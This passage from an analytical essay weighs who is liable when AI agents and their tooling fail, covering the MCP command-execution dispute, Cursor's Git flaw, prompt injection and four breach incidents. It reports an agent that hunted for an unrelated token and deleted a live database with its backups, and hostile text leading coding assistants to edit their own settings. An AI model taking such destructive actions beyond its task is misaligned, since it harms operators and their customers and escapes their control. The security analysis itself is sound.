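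Using contracts to decide who pays works best for companies that can negotiate them. Under CoSAI's timetable, an organisation adds responsibility charts to its vendors' contracts within the first month of implementing CoSAI's framework. A bank may manage that, but a florist who accepts a provider's standard terms online will not. CoSAI also gives providers of agent frameworks the primary responsibility for safety controls around the use of tools, but the volunteers behind the retailer's free framework have no contract with the retailer and may never have agreed to that duty. Even a well-negotiated contract between the retailer and its suppliers may settle who finally pays without giving the customers whose records leaked anyone new to claim from.

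## Who decides whether a behaviour is a flaw

All three views assume that someone has already established that there was a flaw. The product's maker is usually the first to decide that. If it decides that the product behaved as intended, there is no flaw for it to repair or pay for, and responsibility for the whole loss depends on how much access the deployer granted. Amazon took this position after the Capital One theft, saying that its cloud had functioned as designed.

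The ruling on whether a behaviour is a flaw matters even to a careful deployer. In the example of two retailers with the same faulty connector, there was a strong case for charging the vendor for the $20,000 loss that narrow credentials would not have prevented. If the vendor can call the connector's behaviour intended, it owes nothing, and the careful retailer bears that loss even though none of its settings would have prevented it.

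### How MCP starts a local program

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a shared standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, followed by Google DeepMind, according to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. Anthropic gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* notes that Anthropic still maintains the official software kits developers use to build on it.

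The retailer's database connector could be an MCP server, a small program that passes the agent's requests to the database. The server can run on a remote machine or on the same computer as the agent. If it runs locally, the agent's software starts it and exchanges text with it through the operating system's standard input and output, so engineers call this the stdio transport. To start the server, the kit runs a command that it reads from a configuration setting.

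The kit runs whatever program the setting specifies. If that program isn't an MCP server, the kit returns an error, but the program has already run. Anyone who can change the setting can therefore run a program of their choice on that computer, with the same access as the agent's software.

### What OX Security found and proposed

In April 2026 the security company OX Security called this a critical, systemic vulnerability. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports more than 150 million downloads of the affected software and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. The researchers ran commands on six live services with paying customers. They also obtained ten CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities, and rated nine of them critical. At publication, the makers of three products had issued patches and a fourth had added a warning.

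The download figure is a poor guide to how many systems are at risk. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by a critic of Anthropic who promotes a security gateway for agents, attributes 73 million downloads to the official Python kit, 57 million to LiteLLM and 22 million to FastMCP. These add up to 152 million, close to OX's total, but LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the kit, so installing either one normally downloads the kit too, and some installations are counted twice. The post also distinguishes the 7,374 public servers that OX confirmed as vulnerable from the estimated 200,000.

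Developers have often made the same mistake, which is better evidence. The Hacker News (2026) lists five more products, including LibreChat and Cursor, in which other researchers independently reported problems with the same cause over the previous year.

OX asked Anthropic for changes that would reach every product built on the kits:

- Applications would start only servers listed in a fixed manifest, instead of accepting any command.
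- The kits would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to switch on a clearly labelled "dangerous mode" before the command could contain values that change while the software runs.
- Marketplaces for MCP servers would require a security manifest signed by a developer whose identity they had verified.

The last proposal came from a test in which OX submitted a harmless imitation of a malicious server to 11 marketplaces. Nine published it. bdtechtalks reports in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that only GitHub rejected it and that one marketplace did not respond.

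### What Anthropic replied

Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected". Press reports mostly quote only that word, and the longer replies in circulation come from OX's account of its correspondence with Anthropic. In one reply, which flyingpenguin reproduces, Anthropic told OX that starting a program is an explicit part of how local MCP servers work and that the design "does represent a secure default". OX adds, in its own words, that Anthropic considers developers responsible for cleaning the input.

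ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes another statement from Anthropic to OX, which rejected a report because the user has to approve "the file change". This reason applies to a coding assistant that asks permission before it edits a configuration file, but not to a website that passes a visitor's text straight to the kit. Anthropic was therefore probably answering a narrower report than the one OX published.

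OX also says that after the first report, Anthropic updated its security guidance to recommend using stdio adapters with caution. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports OX's complaint that the update left the flaw in place and shifted responsibility to developers.

Other makers gave OX similar answers. LangChain, whose adapter connects its popular agent framework to MCP, said application authors must check input from untrusted sources, and FastMCP's maintainers said they were following the specification. According to OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, some makers also pointed out that they run the commands inside a sandbox. OX accepts that this protects other users' data but says attackers could still get free computing power.

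### The maintainers' security policy

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* sets out what the protocol's maintainers count as a vulnerability. They accept reports of injection bugs, sandbox escapes, leaked credentials and ways around authorisation if the cause lies in the specification or the official software development kits. The policy also lists intentional behaviours that do not qualify.

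Several of these concern the stdio transport. The maintainers explain that the agent's software and the local server may run with equal privileges, and that the kit does not protect either from the other. They reason that a malicious server gains nothing by attacking the program that started it, because it "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". They say that the transport "is not a sandbox", and that anyone who runs a local server with reduced privileges must enforce the isolation.

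The policy clearly makes the deployer responsible for containment, but it covers only part of OX's complaint. It deals with a hostile server that somebody has chosen to run, and in many of OX's cases that person was a stranger using a settings page that the application had left open. The project's other guidance comes closer to covering these cases. According to the security firm Cantina, it treats setting up a local server as a risk of arbitrary code execution and calls for explicit consent, transparency and sandboxing. The maintainers therefore agree with OX about the danger but disagree about who should build the protection.

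### The technical case for each side

The maintainers can argue that starting programs is the function's purpose. Penligent, a security vendor, writes that developer tools have worked this way for decades and that the design is "not inherently wrong". It thinks the risk appears when a product lets a user, an outside request, a model or a marketplace choose which program starts.

A developer of agent software argued in the comments under the Tom's Hardware article that restricting the start command achieves little if someone installs a malicious server, because the attacker also wrote the server and can put the hostile code there instead. The commenter concluded that no change to the kits could fix the problem, and pointed out that the CVE numbers are assigned to the products built on the protocol.

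Filters are also hard to get right. Flowise, a tool for building agents, allowed only certain commands, but OX got past the restriction by giving a permitted command unusual arguments. OX treats this as proof that developers can't be relied on to filter commands safely. But it weakens OX's proposal to block high-risk programs in the kits, since an attacker might get around that filter in the same way.

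OX makes a stronger case for the clearly labelled opt-in. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads its research team, told bdtechtalks that the kits could block arbitrary commands by default and require developers who need them to pass a flag whose name warns against exposing the function to user input. No program would lose a capability, and a developer about to connect a public web form to the function would have to read the warning first. Maintainers could add the flag once, whereas OX's researchers needed more than 30 separate disclosures to get individual products fixed.

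How much the kits could help depends on how the hostile value gets into the setting.

| Route into the setting | What a change to the kits could do | Who else could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A web application accepts it from a visitor | A fixed manifest would block it, and an opt-in would warn the developer | The application's developer, or a deployer that keeps the page off the public internet |
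| A developer installs a malicious server from a marketplace | Very little, because the server itself is hostile | The marketplace, by checking submissions, and the deployer, by isolating the server |
| A coding assistant reads hostile text and edits the setting | A fixed manifest would help if the assistant could not edit that too | The assistant's maker, by requiring approval for the edit |

The commenter is right about marketplaces, and OX is mostly right about web applications. An application that lets strangers choose a command has its own flaw, regardless of what the kit does. But a default that so many developers have misused is a poor one, and the maintainers could improve it without giving up the function.

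The protocol's history helps to explain the disagreement. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), the Linux Foundation body that now hosts MCP, writes that MCP's designers had in mind a single AI application communicating with a server on the same computer. Someone who writes a command into a settings file on their own machine gains no new power. Running such commands became dangerous when other developers made the same function available through web pages. Hardy's compiler went wrong in much the same way, when someone changed the environment around code that had been correct.

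The foundation describes the July 2026 version of the specification as the biggest update since launch, but the update changes little for local servers. Daniel Vaughan writes in his guide for developers, *The MCP 2026-07-28 Release Candidate* (2026), that "nothing changes operationally" for them. According to Model Context Protocol, the remit of the project's security interest group still includes the isolation of local servers, a topic it shares with the transports group.

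### Seven months at Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Its users often open repositories, which are folders of code that may come from strangers. In December 2025 the AI security firm Mindgard found that Cursor on Windows would run a program from inside a repository as soon as the user opened it. Cursor did this because it looked for Git, a standard tool for tracking changes to code, in the repository as well as elsewhere. An attacker could put a malicious program there under Git's name, and it would run with all of the user's access, without Cursor asking first and without any AI model being involved.

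Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026) gives the timeline. Mindgard reported the problem on 15 December and heard nothing of substance for a month, until Cursor's security chief explained that an automated invitation had failed. Mindgard then resubmitted the report through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities (bug bounties). HackerOne closed the report the next day as out of scope, but reopened it when Mindgard objected and reproduced the problem. On 20 January, HackerOne confirmed that Cursor had the details. Mindgard asked for news in February, March and April, got no answer, and published on 14 July.

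Cursor replied a day later in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026). It took responsibility for failing to keep the researchers informed but did not apologise for anything in the product. It argued that it shares responsibility with its customers for whatever enters a workspace or an agent's context. Customers choose the code, instructions, outside content, MCP servers and tools, and Cursor supplies controls for managing the risk. Its bug bounty generally excludes problems that depend on hostile material already being in the workspace or context. Cursor added that the problem affected only Windows, and that cautious customers could switch on Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode.

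The argument's terms come from cloud computing, where customers can see the settings they choose. Capital One could have looked up what its firewall had permission to read, but a developer who opened a folder in Cursor had no sign that doing so would run anything. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026) makes this objection and argues that responsibility can be shared only when the software shows users the decisions they are expected to make. Mindgard adds that Workspace Trust was off by default and that its restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for.

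It was also unclear whether the setting would have worked. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this depended on whether Cursor looked for Git before or after checking the folder's status. Another security firm, Cymulate, had found that GitHub's command-line assistant ran such a program before asking the user anything about trust.

Mindgard sells security testing, but the precedents it cites are hard to dismiss. The makers of Git Credential Manager Core fixed the same kind of weakness in 2020, and Mindgard lists several other tools with similar fixes, including GitPython and Git LFS. The usual fix is to look for Git only in trusted locations. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told The Hacker News that Microsoft's VS Code, the editor Cursor is based on, does not have the problem.

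### One weakness, several verdicts

Cymulate had reported the same class of weakness to several makers by June 2026, and The Hacker News compared their answers.

| Maker and product | Verdict on the report | Repair by early June |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, Copilot CLI | Accepted it and paid a bounty, then lowered the severity to "low" | None |
| Google, Gemini CLI | Agreed that it was valid | None |
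| OpenAI, Codex desktop app | "Not Applicable", because an attacker who can replace Git already has access to the system | None |
| Cursor, Cursor CLI | "Informative", because the attack needs a malicious program to be present | None |

OpenAI's reason addresses a different attack from the one Cymulate described, in which the attacker replaces nothing and only publishes a repository for someone else to open. The differing verdicts suggest that a bounty decision is weak evidence of whether a flaw exists. A bounty's scope determines what a company will pay researchers for, and Mindgard accepts that each company may choose its own. The scope doesn't determine whether customers are safe, and neither does accepting a report, since the two makers that accepted the reports had still not released a fix.

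Makers don't have the final say, because others can register a vulnerability over their objection. Cursor's problem received a CVE number on 17 July. The record came through the security company VulnCheck. MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) credits Mindgard and rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) classes the problem as an "untrusted search path", a weakness type listed in MITRE's catalogue.

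Cursor has since repaired it. In August the company added to its statement that the editor now finds Git by a checked, absolute location and rejects any copy inside the open folder. It told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. In a forum thread, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a Cursor staff member confirmed that the code had changed. The date of the repair is less certain. A customer on Cursor's forum (2026) cited a press quotation in which Cursor said it had addressed the issue on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published, but Cursor's reply two days later mentioned no repair.

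That confusion resulted from the original verdict. A company that acknowledges a vulnerability normally publishes an advisory so that customers know which versions to replace. In mid-July, The Hacker News checked all 33 of Cursor's advisories and found nothing about this problem. The customer on the forum had to test a recent version and then ask whether the result was deliberate. Under a shared responsibility model, customers are responsible for installing updates, but they can't do that reliably if the maker hasn't announced that something needs fixing.

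### What the operator authorised

A flaw, as defined at the start, lets someone make a component do what its *operator* did not authorise, so the test is what the operator authorised, not what the maker intended. A developer who opens a folder in Cursor has authorised it to display the code and probably to query Git for its history, but not to run a stranger's program. Cursor therefore had a flaw, whether or not its bug bounty covered it.

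The same test applies to the MCP cases. An engineer who writes a command into a settings file has authorised the program it names, so if that program turns out to be malicious, the flaw is in the MCP server or the marketplace that offered it. If a retailer installs an agent framework and visitors to its website can choose which programs run on its servers, the framework has a flaw, because the retailer did not authorise visitors to do that.

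Makers can object that operators rarely write down what they authorise, and that someone who uses a product accepts its documented behaviour. Documentation should carry some weight, especially between companies with engineers to read it. But it can't settle the question alone, because a maker could then excuse any weakness by documenting it. MCPProxy (2026), which makes security software for MCP, distinguishes "expected behavior" from "secure behavior", and a product can behave as expected without being secure.

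Dempsey's test of a reasonable alternative design is a useful second check. Cursor could look for Git elsewhere without losing anything its users wanted, and it eventually did. MCP's maintainers could not stop the kits from starting programs, but they could make the risky use harder to choose by accident. The flaw would then extend only as far as the available repair, covering the whole behaviour in Cursor's case but only the unguarded default in MCP's.

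### Whether anyone can repair prompt injection

Prompt injection clearly meets the first test for a flaw, since the retailer never authorised a stranger to direct its agent. It does badly on the second because nobody has a design that removes it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form becomes part of a database command, by sending the command and the text separately, but a language model receives instructions and other text through the same channel.

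OpenAI and Anthropic both say they can't guarantee a model will resist every injection. They would benefit if customers and courts accepted this, since it lowers what people can expect of them. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which sells no models, reached a similar conclusion in David C's paper, and this makes the companies' statement more credible.

Makers may be able to reduce a risk even if nobody can remove it. Anthropic's tests of a single model, for example, gave very different results depending on the setting and the safeguards. It therefore makes sense to treat part of the risk as a repairable flaw and the rest as a lasting property of the technology.

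Suppose, with invented figures, that the retailer's agent has a 2% chance of compromise in a year, and that the best safeguards available at a reasonable price would bring this down to 0.5%. With $5 million at stake, the repairable part of the expected loss is

(0.02 − 0.005) × $5,000,000 = $75,000 a year,

and the part that no maker could have removed is

0.005 × $5,000,000 = $25,000 a year.

After a leak, nobody can tell from the email whether better safeguards would have stopped that particular attack. A court could say only that they would have stopped three such attacks in four. The 0.5% standard would also need constant revision because the best available safeguards keep improving, so a model that met it when the retailer bought it might fall short a year later.

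### How makers handle reports of injection

When makers decide which reports to accept, they already tend to take responsibility for a missing barrier around the model, but not for the model's tendency to follow hostile text. OX found that hostile content could lead several coding assistants to edit their own MCP settings. Only Windsurf received a CVE number for this, because only Windsurf made the edit without asking the user. The other makers told OX that a user's approval counts as permission, even if the user doesn't understand what the change will do.

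Amazon drew a similar line for its coding tool, Kiro. According to The Hacker News, it assigned a CVE number and issued a patch for a flaw that let the agent write a file that would later run automatically. In the Cursor dispute, by contrast, the company's list of inputs for which customers are responsible includes prompts and external content, and an injection hidden in a web page is both. Cursor has still published and fixed other weaknesses, including an escape from its agent's sandbox in February 2026.

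Tool suppliers have exclusions too. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server*, which covers a connector to a store of passwords and keys, excludes the underlying model's "inherent vulnerabilities" from its threat model. This is reasonable, since HashiCorp didn't train the model. But if the model's provider regards susceptibility to prompt injection as a known limitation, and the coding tool's maker regards hostile text as the customer's input, a deployer may find no maker willing to accept the report.

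In this arrangement, one click of approval determines whether an edit counts as a critical vulnerability or the user's own decision. That is fair when the request explains that a new program is about to run, but much less fair when the user sees only a line of configuration after a long day of similar requests.

### If the property is permanent

The case that whoever grants access answers for the damage is strongest if prompt injection can't be fixed, because a deployer then can't claim that it relied on the model to refuse. But the argument covers only the part of the risk that is permanent. A model that is vulnerable to attacks that competing models resist has an ordinary defect, and the retailer's decision to grant access doesn't excuse it.

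Making a provider pay for a flaw gives it a reason to repair the flaw, if repair is possible. If it isn't, the provider becomes an insurer and will add the expected cost to its price. Those who want providers to pay could still defend that as a way of compensating the customers whose records leaked, who chose neither the model nor the credential. They could also limit the charge to the repairable part of the flaw and add a duty to warn. A provider that advertises an agent for reading public email, while knowing how often hostile email succeeds, has made a choice about risk even though it can't eliminate the cause.

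The layered view needs the smallest adjustment if susceptibility to injection is permanent. Under CoSAI's scheme, the model provider answers for that susceptibility, which can then only mean keeping it as low as current methods allow. The provider's duty to document known weaknesses also becomes more valuable. The application's developer and the deployer would need measurements of how often attacks succeed in a setting like their own, so that they can design limits that assume some attacks get through. They would also need to be told when that rate changes, since a provider's update to a hosted model can immediately change the risk of every agent that uses it.

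## Who in practice sets what an agent can reach

Whether or not a maker accepts that its product has a flaw, the size of the loss depends on what the agent could reach. The case for holding deployers responsible assumes that they decide this, as the retailer did when its engineers gave the support agent a credential for all 500,000 records. Capital One also fits, because it set its own firewall's permissions. The assumption is harder to apply to four incidents from 2025 and 2026. For each, it helps to ask where the flaw was, who issued the credential that the damage depended on, whether anyone could have narrowed that credential's access, and who bore the loss.

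### A token for web addresses that could delete a database

PocketOS, the small company whose coding agent deleted its live database, had a credential that could do far more than the company realised. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, writes that rental businesses use its software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and that some can't operate without it. The agent was Cursor's, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

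A post on bubbles.town describes what happened. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It had no token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. It then deleted the volume, which held the live database, with one command. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too.

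PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting live storage. The token wasn't limited to staging, and Railway didn't ask for confirmation before deleting the storage. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, PocketOS hadn't realised that the token allowed this.

Most of this account comes from Crane, and some comes from the agent, which Crane asked to explain itself afterwards. The Verge advises caution about the agent's account. A model asked why it did something will usually produce a plausible answer, but that answer isn't a record of what caused the action. The breadth of the token and the location of the backups are firmer evidence because they don't depend on the agent's explanation, and they matter more for deciding who set what it could reach.

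### Four shares of the PocketOS loss

This was an accident of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind when they recommended least privilege, and no attacker was involved. Each of the four companies controlled something that could have prevented or reduced the loss.

| Company | What it controlled | What could have prevented or reduced the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, the agent's maker | The harness that carried out the agent's commands | Stopping for approval before a deletion |
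| Anthropic, the model provider | How the model tends to respond to an obstacle | Training that made the model more likely to stop and ask |
| Railway, the cloud provider | What the token could do, and where the backups were | A token limited to domains, a confirmation step, or backups outside the volume |
| PocketOS, the customer | Which files the agent could read, and any copies of its own | Keeping the token away from the agent, or keeping a recent copy elsewhere |

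Crane blames Cursor's agent, Railway's interface and an industry that "markets AI safety faster than it ships it". Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, responded publicly and helped restore data within an hour of joining the discussion, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). His help was valuable, but it was not an admission of fault.

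Cursor and Anthropic have published general positions that would put much of the responsibility on PocketOS. In its later dispute with Mindgard, Cursor argued that customers share responsibility for whatever enters a workspace, which would presumably include a file containing a token. Anthropic asks customers to think carefully about the permissions they give an agent. Neither position accounts well for a customer that thought its token was for managing web addresses.

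The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a non-profit that supports journalists, attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to the live system. But if the agent was working in staging and had to search for the token, PocketOS made no such decision and instead carelessly left the token where the agent could find it. Isolating the agent from unrelated files would have prevented the deletion, but the company's mistake was more about where it kept the token than about what it wanted the agent to do.

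Railway had more control than PocketOS over how much damage the mistake could cause. It knew which commands its tokens allowed, while PocketOS would have had to study the documentation or test the token to find out. Railway could also have narrowed what tokens allowed for every customer at once. If Railway already offered a token limited to domains, PocketOS should have used it and bears more of the responsibility. If every token carried the same authority, PocketOS could only guard the token, do without it or use another host.

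A customer that pays for backups may reasonably expect them to survive the loss of the original, but a company whose clients depend on it also has reason to check that they would. A recent copy stored separately would have limited the damage whichever component had failed.

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, records a 30-hour outage and harm to PocketOS's customers. ChatAI reported at the time that fully reconstructing the data would take weeks, though PocketOS eventually recovered it. The customers, which were rental businesses, lost the use of their booking systems even though they had chosen neither the agent nor the cloud provider.

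### Whether a person would have refused the deletion

A confirmation step might not have prevented the deletion. Someone might have approved a request that showed only the volume's ID, particularly if the agent had described the deletion as a repair to the staging system.

The value of the approval step also depends on whether people read the requests, and the share they approve is a poor measure of that. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. A user who reads every request and judges each one correctly approves 99% and stops all ten harmful actions, while a user who clicks through without reading approves 100% and stops none.

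A high approval rate can therefore occur even when users are careful and the agent behaves well. Researchers could learn more by inserting some requests that a careful user should refuse, in a test system where approval does no damage, and counting how many people refuse them. Varying the wording would also help to separate careless users from unclear requests. That distinction affects responsibility, because the deployer can train its employees but the agent's maker usually writes the requests.

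For PocketOS, a token that could only change web addresses would have prevented the deletion, whatever anyone approved.

### One chatbot vendor and hundreds of companies

PocketOS kept its own token, but in the Salesloft Drift theft of August 2025, a vendor held its customers' tokens. CyberInsider describes Drift as a marketing chatbot platform, owned by Salesloft, that many businesses had connected to Salesforce, an online system for customer records. The connections used OAuth tokens, which let one program use an account in another without knowing its password. Between 8 and 18 August, thieves used tokens from compromised Drift integrations to enter the Salesforce systems of hundreds of companies and copy support data in bulk.

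As at Snowflake, the thieves used valid credentials, and the system that held the data accepted them. They didn't need to trick the chatbot's AI with hidden instructions. The Snowflake passwords came from customers' own users, but the Drift tokens came from an integration that the customers didn't run.

Cloudflare, which provides security and network services for websites, was one of the victims. Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025) reports that the thieves had access to Cloudflare's Salesforce system from 12 to 17 August. They took customers' contact details and the subject lines and text of support cases. According to The Record, Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, six days after the thieves' access had ended.

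Cloudflare then searched the stolen text for passwords and tokens and found 104 tokens for its own services. It replaced all of them and found no suspicious activity connected with them. Customers sometimes include logs or credentials in support requests, and Cloudflare told them to treat anything they had sent that way as compromised.

An agent's reach can grow without anybody changing a permission, as it did with those tokens. Cloudflare had connected the Drift chatbot to a system containing support records. Customers had put keys to their Cloudflare accounts in some of those records, probably without knowing that the chatbot's vendor had any connection to the records. A review of Drift's permissions would have shown access to support cases, but not to customers' accounts. The same problem arises in Anthropic's example of an agent that works out salaries from offer letters in shared storage,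 because the list of approved systems doesn't identify that storage as sensitive.

### What a Drift customer could have narrowed

The deployer's critics have a fair argument, because each company had approved its own connection and could have declined to connect Drift or asked whether a marketing chatbot needed to read support cases. Hackread's *Cloudflare Confirms Data Breach Tied to Salesloft Drift and Salesforce* reports that Cloudflare afterwards began to readmit outside integrations under stricter controls and set new rules for replacing credentials. This suggests that Cloudflare had some room to limit integrations before the breach, though the stricter controls may also have made the tools less convenient.

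But no customer could reduce what the thieves gained from the other connections. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vendor holds tokens for 500 companies and each token opens 10,000 records. Whoever steals the whole collection can reach

500 × 10,000 = 5,000,000 records.

If one careful company cuts its token's reach from 10,000 records to 1,000, its own exposure falls by 90%, but the total exposed through the vendor falls by less than 0.2%, from 5,000,000 records to 4,991,000. The vendor remains almost as attractive a target. Only the vendor can decide how to store the tokens and keep each customer's separate, so it has a duty to protect them that customers' own efforts can't replace.

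CyberScoop reported that the theft affected former Drift customers as well as current ones, presumably because their connections had stayed active after their contracts ended. Customers should revoke a product's access when they stop using it, but the vendor also knows which customers have left and no longer needs their tokens.

After learning of the theft, Salesloft revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce for all its customers before notifying them, according to The Record. Hundreds of companies acting separately would almost certainly have taken longer. A party that can switch off every connection at once greatly affects the blast radius, even if the customers granted the access.

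### Cloudflare accepts responsibility for its choice

Cloudflare accepted responsibility itself rather than blaming only Salesloft. Its security leaders wrote, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, "We are responsible for the choice of tools we use". They apologised and said the breach had let customers down.

The statement is more credible than a model provider's assertion that customers are responsible, because Cloudflare was accepting blame itself. Cloudflare also had a commercial reason to be candid, since it sells security and needs its customers' trust. However, it accepted accountability only for choosing Drift. It did not accept that it had caused the flaw in Salesloft's systems or promise to compensate anyone for the theft.

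Holding a customer accountable for its choice of vendor makes sense even if the customer had little control over the vendor's storage. Cloudflare's own customers had no contract with Salesloft through Cloudflare and no say in whether Cloudflare used a marketing chatbot, so Cloudflare was the company they could question. But a buyer can judge a vendor only by what it can learn, and a diligent review of Drift might not have found the weakness that the thieves later used.

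### Anthropic as somebody else's customer

Anthropic tells deployers to limit what their agents can reach, but in October 2026 it was the customer relying on others' software. Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken Anthropic's bug bounty rules, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the flaws were in business software Anthropic used. *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026), a machine-written summary, lists meeting notes, pay and job offer details,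 and Slack messages among the exposed material. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said its own monitoring detected part of the intrusion before Cathedral contacted it, and that it closed off the access within the day. If that account is right, Anthropic had no control over the flaws but had kept its most valuable assets out of their reach. Because the agents were the researchers' tools, the incident is evidence about dependence on suppliers, not about how well companies contain their own agents.

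### An internal AI tool at Binance

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance is the best support for the claim that deployers control reach, because the exchange controlled the accounts, the wallets and the AI tool involved. It began in June 2026, when an engineer on the exchange's wallet development team downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned who else worked on the wallets.

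In September another engineer, who was looking for a new job, downloaded malware disguised as a coding test for a company that didn't exist. On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' computers, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). Nine days later they used one developer's computer and credentials stolen from the other to start the transfers, and took about $6.3 billion.

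Press accounts differ on how much the AI mattered. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) attributes the theft in its headline to employees' "vibe coding", or having AI write software for them. The wallet engineer had been trying to install an AI coding tool in June, but the infection came from a malicious advertisement, and Binance replaced that computer months before the theft. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, gives a more careful account in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal thinks using the victim's own AI tool was new, but that every other step was conventional and "None of it required a model".

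Segal also lists an "over-broad deployment permission" among the causes. That permission probably affected the size of the loss more than the AI tool did. The tool helped the attackers move from one employee's computer to others. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, said that the attackers had used an engineer's laptop to reach a service and had submitted withdrawals through that service. The company had found no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked.

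The protection of the keys therefore seems to have worked, but keeping a credential secret is of limited use if attackers can get the program that holds it to use it for them. The signing service was another confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

Binance controlled the permissions, and only a limited number of its engineers had direct access to wallets. Restricting access was sensible, but it also gave attackers a reason to spend months targeting those few people. Requiring independent approval from outside the wallet team for large transfers might have limited the loss from a compromised developer, as long as the same compromised computer could not supply that approval.

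Binance promised to cover all losses from its emergency fund and its own money. It had frozen about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets by 3 November, which left roughly

$6.3 billion − $2.85 billion = $3.45 billion

beyond its control. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the exchange had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October. Customers temporarily lost the ability to deposit and withdraw, but the main financial loss stayed with the company that had set the permissions. Few deployers could make the same promise.

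### How quickly someone can take access back

An attacker can do less damage with a permission if someone can withdraw it in time, and the party that granted it may not be best able to withdraw it. At Binance, the attackers removed 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes. The exchange suspended withdrawals in response to an internal alert, but The Korea Times reports that this could not stop every unauthorised transfer. Binance had to build new procedures to revoke authorisations that the attackers had created, which slowed its response. The last transfer took place nearly four hours after the first.

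Procedures prepared and tested beforehand would have shortened those four hours, but they could hardly have saved the XRP. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to revoke the token. When losses happen this quickly, a deployer needs limits that are already in place when the agent acts, or a way to reverse the action afterwards. Thefts that last for days leave more time to revoke access, but only if someone notices them. The Drift thieves had access to Cloudflare's records for several days, but Cloudflare didn't know about the misuse and so couldn't respond.

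Deployers only partly control what an agent can reach. A deployer can refuse a connection or isolate an agent from files it doesn't need. But it can narrow a credential only as far as the issuer's product allows, and it can't protect tokens that a vendor stores. A court asking what a well-contained deployment would have lost should therefore consider which limits the deployer could have chosen, and whether the documentation would have made that choice clear to a customer like the deployer.

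Four incidents can't establish how common over-broad permissions are, because each became public after something had gone wrong. Thousands of companies or very few may have a token like PocketOS's in a forgotten file. Cloudflare's count of 104 tokens covers only those it found in one company's stolen support records. A random sample of working agents would give a better estimate, if investigators compared the permissions each agent held with those its tasks required. They would need to include rare tasks, since an agent that sends a safety recall once in five years may still need access to every customer.

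| Case | Where the flaw was | Who issued the credential | Could it have been narrower? | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The agent's choice to delete the volume, and a cloud interface that asked for no confirmation | Railway, when PocketOS created a token for managing domains | Railway could have limited it; PocketOS could have kept it away from the agent | PocketOS and the rental businesses that used its software |
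| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | The compromised Drift integration | Salesforce, after each customer approved the connection; the Drift integration held the tokens | Probably, but each customer could limit only its own connection | The connected companies and the people whose data leaked |
| Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026 | Third-party business software | Not publicly established | Unclear for the business systems; Anthropic said its source code and model weights stayed out of reach | Anthropic, and the employees and customers whose details were exposed |
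| Binance, June to October 2026 | Infected employee computers, and internal systems that accepted the attackers' commands | Binance | Yes, by Binance | Binance, which pledged to cover all customer losses |

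## What each liability rule gives the parties reason to do

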